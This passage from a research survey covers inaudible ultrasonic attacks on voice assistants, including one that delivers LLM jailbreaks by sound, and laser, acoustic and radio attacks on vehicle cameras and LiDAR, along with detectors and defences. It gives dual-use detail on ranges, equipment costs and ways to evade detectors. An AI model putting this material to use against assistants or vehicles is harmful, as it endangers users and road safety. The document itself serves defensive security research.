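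Other groups have since extended the range further. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (2025) reports that a later version of DolphinAttack reached an iPhone X from 19.8 metres but needed bulky equipment and external power. The 2025 attack, which uses equipment that fits in a travel bag, reached 8.85 metres and averaged 76% accuracy across five voice assistants.

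Two more attacks do not need a clear path from the attacker to the device. Xia, Chen and Shouhuai Xu (2023), in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (Nuit)*, delivered commands through ordinary speakers, so the attacker could be in a different place. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SUAD*, sent ultrasound through solid materials to get past barriers. The short range of the 2017 experiments was partly a limit of the equipment, although each of these newer methods has its own requirements.

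These results also suggest that any changes Amazon, Apple or Google had made since 2017 to make individual products harder to attack had not removed the weakness from voice assistants in general by 2025.

Research has moved on to assistants built on large language models. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) uses sound at the upper edge of human hearing to deliver jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. These prompts are much longer than commands like "Turn on airplane mode", and earlier inaudible attacks could not reproduce them reliably because they were too sensitive to the device and the room.

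### Changing the hardware

The most direct defence is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues recommended this in 2017, but Zhejiang University pointed out that a new design does not protect people who already own a vulnerable phone.

They also proposed a circuit that would cancel the attack before the filter. It would detect amplitude-modulated ultrasound, recover the speech it carried, and subtract that speech from the microphone's signal. Ordinary speech would pass through unchanged because it has no matching ultrasonic copy. The team did not report building the circuit.

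More recent proposals would add protection around an existing microphone. In *MetaGuardian*, Ning, Wang and Tang (2025) build a specially shaped acoustic structure into the device's casing, without changing its software or electronics. Liu, Zhu and colleagues defend against their own attack by playing a second ultrasonic signal that garbles the hidden command but not normal speech.

### Detecting the attack in software

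Software can protect devices that people already own, provided it can tell a command recovered from ultrasound from a spoken one. In a first attempt, described in the DolphinAttack paper, Zhang and colleagues recorded "Hey Siri" in 12 synthetic voices, once each as normal sound and once by ultrasound. They trained a simple classifier on 10 of the 24 recordings, and it labelled the other 14 correctly.

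That test is too small to show how well the method would work in practice. Only seven of the 14 recordings were attacks, and a detector that misses a quarter of attacks would still catch all seven about 13% of the time. Every recording also contained the same phrase.

Roy, Shen and colleagues based their detector on the distortion term, (B/2)·m². Squaring a voice signal leaves a faint signal below 50 Hz that rises and falls with the voice's loudness, and normal speech has almost no energy in that band. An attacker could add noise to hide this pattern, but the noise would add suspicious energy to the same band. The detector caught 98% of attacks, and 97% of its alarms were correct.

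The Zhejiang team doubted that this detector would work on every device. In their experiments, one of the features it uses appeared on a Samsung phone but not on two iPhone models. They also cited another group's finding that a skilled attacker can hide all of the features. The Zhejiang team's next detector did not depend on how a particular microphone distorts sound.

### EarArray

*EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) relies on how sound travels around an object. A 500 Hz sound has a wavelength of about 68 cm, so it bends easily around a smart speaker 10 cm wide and reaches every side at a similar strength. At 25 kHz the wavelength is only 1.4 cm, so the speaker's body blocks much of the sound and leaves the far side in an acoustic shadow. Air also absorbs ultrasound more quickly than audible sound.

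A device with microphones on several sides can measure the difference. Each microphone recovers the same command, but the one facing the attacker records it much more strongly than the one at the back. EarArray compares the strength and frequency content of the recordings and passes the results to a classifier. The microphone with the strongest recording also shows roughly which direction the attack came from.

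The team tested EarArray with commands from 25 volunteers and a synthetic voice. EarArray detected attacks with 99% accuracy and identified their direction with at least 97.89% accuracy in each of four quadrants. Accuracy stayed high at every distance tested, but the longest was 3 metres, so the experiments do not cover the longer-range attacks.

The main doubt is whether these results would carry over to real products. The researchers could not access the separate recordings from each microphone on phones and smart speakers, so they built a cylinder with five microphones, four of them around the side, and a phone-sized block with three. The commercial smart speakers that the team surveyed had all their microphones on the top surface, where the shadow is harder to measure. The phone-sized device is closer to existing hardware, since many phones have microphones on different sides, and its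 accuracy was above 96.8%.

An attacker can also make the sound more even by using two speakers. Roy, Shen and colleagues considered a similar defence in 2018 but rejected it after defeating it with two ultrasound beams from opposite directions. When the Zhejiang team tried this against EarArray, with both speakers at the same distance, accuracy fell to 91.1% and the system missed about one attack in seven. The drop was smaller than the 2018 result suggested, but a persistent attacker would still have a reasonable chance of success.

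### Learning what normal speech looks like

The lab's next detector needs neither several microphones nor examples of attacks. In *Learning Normality is Enough*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2023) reasoned that attacks look different on every device, while recordings of normal speech have much in common. They trained a system called NormDetect only on normal recordings. NormDetect rebuilds each new command's pattern of frequencies from the normal patterns it has stored. The errors are larger for commands sent by ultrasound than for ordinary speech, and a large error triggers an alarm.

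Li and colleagues tested NormDetect on 383,320 audio samples from 24 devices, a far stronger test than the 14 recordings used in 2017. Given a random attack and a random normal recording, it rates the attack as more suspicious 99.48% of the time on average. Liu, Lin and colleagues later reported in *MicGuard* (2024) an average of 98% on the same measure for a detector that covers recorders and other sensors as well as phones and tablets.

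NormDetect's equal error rate is 2.23%, which means that when it is set to miss 2.23% of attacks, it also rejects 2.23% of genuine commands. At that setting, someone who gives an assistant ten commands a day would have one wrongly rejected about every four or five days. A manufacturer could make NormDetect less sensitive to avoid annoying customers, but it would then miss more attacks.

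## Later attacks on vehicle cameras and LiDAR, and their effect on whole vehicles

Between 2021 and 2025 the lab published four attacks on the cameras and LiDARs that driving systems use to detect other cars, people and traffic lights. The 2016 tests had mostly jammed a Tesla's sensors. The later attacks target perception, the software that identifies objects and traffic signals in sensor data. The attacker tries to make it miss a car, report one that isn't there or misread a traffic light.

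### Poltergeist: blurring a picture with sound

Camera shake blurs pictures, so many cameras contain motion sensors and a stabiliser, which compensates for the movement by shifting the lens or the image sensor, or by correcting the image in software. In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used sound to make the stabiliser blur pictures that would have been sharp. They played sound at a frequency close to the motion sensors' resonant frequency, which made the sensors register movement that had not happened, and the stabiliser compensated for it.

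The amount of blur depends on the false reading. Suppose the sensors report a sideways acceleration a while the camera exposes the image for a time T. Something that accelerates from rest covers a distance of ½aT², so the stabiliser corrects for a shift of that size. With a lens of focal length f, the image of an object at distance u moves by

L = (f/u) · ½aT²

A false rotation smears the image through an angle equal to the rotation speed multiplied by the exposure time. The team could produce a false reading of 0.5 radians per second, which gives a smear of 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, with an exposure of 1/50 of a second.

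Blur changes the outlines and colours that an object detector relies on. In one street scene, slight blur reduced a detector's confidence score for a car from 0.997 to 0.919, and with moderate blur the detector missed the car. In another scene, the detector labelled an empty part of the image as a person, a boat or a car, depending on the blur. The team searched for blurs that would cause such errors by simulating them on a picture of the scene and checking the detector's confidence scores, so they did not need to know how the detector worked.

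Making a detector mislabel an object is much easier than making it give a particular wrong label. In simulations on one set of street images, the team changed the label that the YOLO V5 detector gave an object 99.6% of the time, but obtained the specific wrong label they wanted only 34.1% of the time. For the detector from Apollo, an open driving platform developed by the Chinese company Baidu, the figures were 67.0% and 16.6%.

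### Rolling Colors: changing a traffic light with a laser

Most digital cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of an image one after another, so a brief flash of light affects only some of the rows. In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022) used laser pulses to put a coloured stripe across the traffic light in the image. A green stripe could make the software classify a red light as green, and a red stripe could do the opposite.

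A continuous laser would tint or blind the whole image, and the software might then fail to detect the traffic light. That is less useful to an attacker, because a car with a detailed map can slow down if it doesn't detect a traffic light where the map shows one. The stripe must therefore change the light's apparent colour without hiding it. A stripe that covered the whole light barely affected detection, but one that covered only part of it often disrupted detection, probably because it broke up the light's outline.

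The team tested five stationary cameras with two recognition systems, one of them Apollo's. The systems classified red lights as green in about 21% of cases and green lights as red in about 45%. The most vulnerable camera, a model thought to be used in Teslas, had average rates of 30% and 86%. In many of the other cases, the software did not detect the traffic light.

The attacker has to adjust the laser to the particular traffic light and know how often the camera takes an image. Even then, whether the stripe lands on the traffic light is partly luck, because the attacker cannot see the camera's picture. Yan and colleagues propose a shutter that exposes the rows in random order, which scattered the stripe across the image in their simulation. This would require changing how the image sensor works, so it would mainly help future cars.

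### Lasers and radio waves against LiDAR

In 2023 Jin, Ji and colleagues published *PLA-LiDAR*, a laser attack on the software that detects objects in LiDAR data. This data is a cloud of points, one for each laser echo. As in Petit and colleagues' 2015 experiments, the attacker sends false echoes after a chosen delay. A light sensor detects the LiDAR's pulses so that the attacker can time the echoes. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in physical tests this method could both hide real objects and create false ones.

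The 2024 attack used radio waves instead. Manufacturers shield LiDARs and test them for electromagnetic compatibility, but Jin and colleagues still disturbed several of the sensors' internal circuits.

One target was the LiDAR circuit that receives the laser echoes. A timing error of two-thirds of a nanosecond changes the measured distance by 10 cm, which was about the largest error the team could produce reliably. Stronger interference drowned out the echoes and removed points from the point cloud.

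The team also made the receiving circuit register echoes that did not exist. As in DolphinAttack, they used amplitude modulation, this time to carry the pattern of false echoes on a radio wave. In one test, they added more than 16,000 false points, which formed a wall around the LiDAR. Earlier laser attacks had added at most about 3,000 to the same LiDAR model at the same rotation speed. In another test, the false points formed the shape of a pedestrian.

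The other targets were sensors that check whether the LiDAR is working. A LiDAR monitors its temperature, voltage and motor speed, partly because a laser that stops turning could injure someone's eyes. Under interference, one LiDAR's temperature reading swung between −200 °C and 150 °C instead of staying near 40 °C, and its point cloud disappeared. In a different test, the recorded motor speed fell from 600 to 19 revolutions per minute, and the LiDAR shut down and stayed off until someone restarted it.

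Points could thus disappear either because interference had drowned out the echoes or because the LiDAR had detected a fault and rejected its measurements. To find out which, the team gradually reduced the interference. At some radio frequencies the points returned little by little, which suggests that the echoes were emerging from the noise. At others they all came back at once, as one would expect when a fault warning clears.

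Jin and colleagues tested five LiDAR models. They could remove every point from two and some points from the other three. Only two models shut down, both older designs, and the antenna had to be within 30 cm of one and 50 cm of the other.

Three of the five models send coded laser pulses, which can help a LiDAR tell its own echoes from false ones. The coding did not protect them from losing points, since removing points doesn't require imitating an echo. The team demonstrated the false points only on the two models without coded pulses.

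### Tests on moving cars

Three of the four papers include experiments with a moving car.

| Study | Set-up | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Loudspeaker about 10 cm from a phone camera, both inside the car | 20–30 km/h on average | Chosen object hidden in 95–100% of images; false object created in 17–76% |
| Yan and colleagues | Laser inside the car, with the camera | 5–20 km/h | Colour misread in 23 of 27 trials |
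| Yan and colleagues | Laser at the roadside, 40–80 metres away | Up to 20 km/h | Colour misread in 25 of 88 trials |
| Jin and colleagues | Antenna in a car driving close to the target | Below 10 km/h | Attacker's car hidden in 436 of 500 frames |
| Jin and colleagues | Antenna at the roadside, within 4 metres | Below 10 km/h | Attacker's car hidden in 167 of 200 frames |

The Poltergeist result is the weakest evidence about attacks from outside the vehicle. The team used a phone in place of a car's own camera and put the loudspeaker almost against it. With more power, they could produce the same false motion reading from 1.1 metres, but that is still a short distance on a road.

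In the two laser experiments, the attack succeeded 85% of the time when the laser travelled with the camera but 28% of the time when someone aimed it by hand from the roadside. The operator kept the laser on the camera in 77 of the 88 roadside trials, so complete misses explain only a small part of the drop. Yan and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the unsteady light that reached the camera and expect automatic aiming to work better. From the roadside, turning red lights green worked more often (16 of 38 trials) than turning green lights red (9 of 50), the reverse of the stationary tests.

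Radio-wave attacks on LiDAR need much less precise aim than laser attacks. In a test from one metre away, the attack still hid a car when the antenna pointed up to 35 degrees to the side. But the greatest distance at which Jin and colleagues hid a car was 5.5 metres, whereas laser attacks have worked from more than 30 metres.

The team's original radio equipment, a signal generator and amplifier, cost about $52,000. The team later produced all four effects with a $2,300 set-up, and all but the false points with a $168 one. An attacker would still have to find out which frequencies affect a particular LiDAR, and the team expected that search to need the more expensive equipment.

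The LiDAR results are also for individual frames. The hidden car still appeared in about one frame in eight while the attacker drove close by. Driving software usually tracks objects over time and may treat a car it has just detected as still present. The experiment did not test whether such tracking would have defeated the attack.

### From a false reading to a dangerous manoeuvre

None of these three papers reports a real car that steered or braked because of the false data. The closest evidence comes from a driving simulator. Yan and colleagues fed the misread colours from their most successful traffic-light attacks to Apollo, which was driving a simulated car. Apollo began to brake or move off less than half a second after the colour changed. In some runs it drove through a red light and collided with other traffic, and in others it stopped in the middle of a junction.

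The longest misreadings in the experiments on a real car lasted more than a second, long enough to start such a response. But the simulation used only the best results, and the team had no production self-driving car, so they could not test whether other safeguards would intervene. Ji and colleagues also write that it is "not clear what products today are at risk" from Poltergeist.

In the lab's survey of sensor weaknesses, Xiao and colleagues examine three features of modern control systems that can stop a false reading from causing harm: feedback control, sensor fusion and machine-learning perception. They conclude that each helps but none gives complete protection.

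A system with feedback control repeatedly measures the result of its actions and corrects any error. This can make an attack easier to notice, because the system can roughly predict the next measurement. For example, a car that is braking hard should not appear to speed up. Feedback can also smooth out brief disturbances. Drone flight controllers are unaffected by most of the rapid oscillations that sound produces in their gyroscopes.

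Poltergeist does harm by making a camera's stabiliser correct for shaking that never happened, which moves a steady picture. Errors can also build up, because a vehicle's control system sums its gyroscope's readings to estimate direction. A false reading of one degree per second produces a ten-degree error after ten seconds.

Sensor fusion lets a system compare several sensors, and an attacker will usually find it hard to deceive all of them at once. But fusion does not treat every sensor equally. A common method gives each measurement a weight that depends on its uncertainty:

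weight of sensor i = (1/σᵢ²) ÷ (sum of 1/σ² over all sensors)

where σ is the typical error. Suppose a car estimates its position from GPS with a typical error of 1 metre and from LiDAR with a typical error of 0.1 metres. GPS gets about 1% of the weight, so a false GPS signal has little effect. If poor conditions raise the LiDAR error to 3 metres, GPS gets 90%, and whoever controls the GPS signal largely controls the estimate.

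Xiao and colleagues cite an attack of this type by Shen and others on a system that combined GPS, LiDAR and motion sensors. When the LiDAR and motion sensor readings were both uncertain, false GPS signals could dominate the combined result. The attacker has to wait for such a moment or find a way to cause one.

Jin and colleagues tested how well fusing camera and LiDAR data protects object detection. They added random distance errors of up to 10 cm to recorded LiDAR data, then ran two detectors that used only LiDAR and three that also used a camera. All five kept more than 92% of their original accuracy, and the fusion detectors generally did better than the LiDAR-only ones. The weakest fusion detector was the one that detected objects separately with each sensor and combined the results only at the end.

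This is good evidence that small distance errors do little harm. It is much weaker evidence about the more serious LiDAR attacks, because the team tested its object-hiding attack only on a detector without a camera. If the LiDAR data show an empty road and the camera image shows a car, the software still has to select which sensor to use.

The small loss of accuracy also supports the survey's view that machine-learning perception tolerates some noise. But random noise is an easy test. An attacker can search for the disturbance that a detector handles worst, as Ji and colleagues did with blur.

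Extra sensors also add cost and complexity. On a drone, a second set of motion sensors requires changes to both the circuit board and the flight software. As a cheaper alternative, Xiao and colleagues suggest putting several sensing elements with different resonant frequencies inside one accelerometer, so that a single tone cannot disturb them all.

### PhyFuzz: searching for weaknesses automatically

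The lab's researchers found most of these weaknesses by trying signals on one sensor at a time, which is slow and requires expertise. *PhyFuzz*, which Zheng, Wu and colleagues presented in February 2026, automated the search. It adapted fuzzing, which tests software by giving it many unusual inputs and watching for crashes.

PhyFuzz sends sound, laser light or radio waves at a sensor and varies the signal's frequency, strength, phase and modulation. Because sensors rarely crash, it detects a signal's effect by calculating statistics of the sensor's output, such as the average and the spread, and comparing each one with its normal range. If a statistic normally lies between 10 and 12 and a test raises it to 16, it is two range-widths too high. PhyFuzz records that as a whole number, and the numbers for all the statistics together describe how the sensor's output departed from normal.

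Signals that produce a new pattern of numbers stay in a pool, and PhyFuzz alters them to create further tests. It chooses which signal to alter next by a score:

score = 0.2 × deviation from normal + 0.8 × difference from the nearest earlier pattern

For example, a signal with a deviation of 10 that repeats a known pattern scores 2, while a signal with a deviation of 4 that differs from every earlier pattern by 4 scores 4. PhyFuzz therefore works on the second signal, which keeps it from repeatedly finding the same weakness.

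Zheng and colleagues tested 13 sensors of nine types, including accelerometers, microphones, cameras and pressure sensors. They found 46 weaknesses, six of them previously undisclosed. PhyFuzz found the different types of weakness 27 times faster on average than the usual method of stepping through frequencies, but the advantage varied widely. It needed 37 tests instead of 2,802 for one microphone and 300 instead of 800 for one gyroscope.

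Not all of the 46 weaknesses are practical attacks. Sound changed one accelerometer's reading by up to 27% of its range, but radio waves changed a light sensor's reading by only 0.5%. PhyFuzz did not amplify its radio signals, and a stronger signal later made the same light sensor stop working. Sound had no significant effect on the two cameras. Neither had a stabiliser, so a Poltergeist attack would not work on them.

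The tests also used bare components 10 cm from the signal source. A finished product's casing might block some signals, and its software might reject some false readings. Zheng and colleagues did not test LiDARs, but they believe PhyFuzz could find their weaknesses to radio interference.

### How manufacturers responded

Zheng and colleagues reported the six new weaknesses to the companies that sold them the sensors. Most replied that they would inform the manufacturers. Two told the team to contact the manufacturers directly, and those manufacturers asked for details and passed the reports to their security teams. The paper does not record any fixes.

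Jin and colleagues sent their LiDAR findings to the relevant product security teams, with instructions for reproducing the attacks and suggestions for defences. They do not mention a response in their account of the disclosure. In its 2016 statement, Tesla at least said whether it would change its cars.

Jin and colleagues recommend better shielding, filters and circuits that cancel interference common to two wires. These are ordinary engineering measures, but they all add cost. One of the five LiDARs they tested showed no distance errors under interference, which suggests that its receiving circuit was better protected than the others. They also propose updating electromagnetic compatibility standards, because LiDARs that had passed the existing tests were still vulnerable to interference from equipment that anyone can buy.
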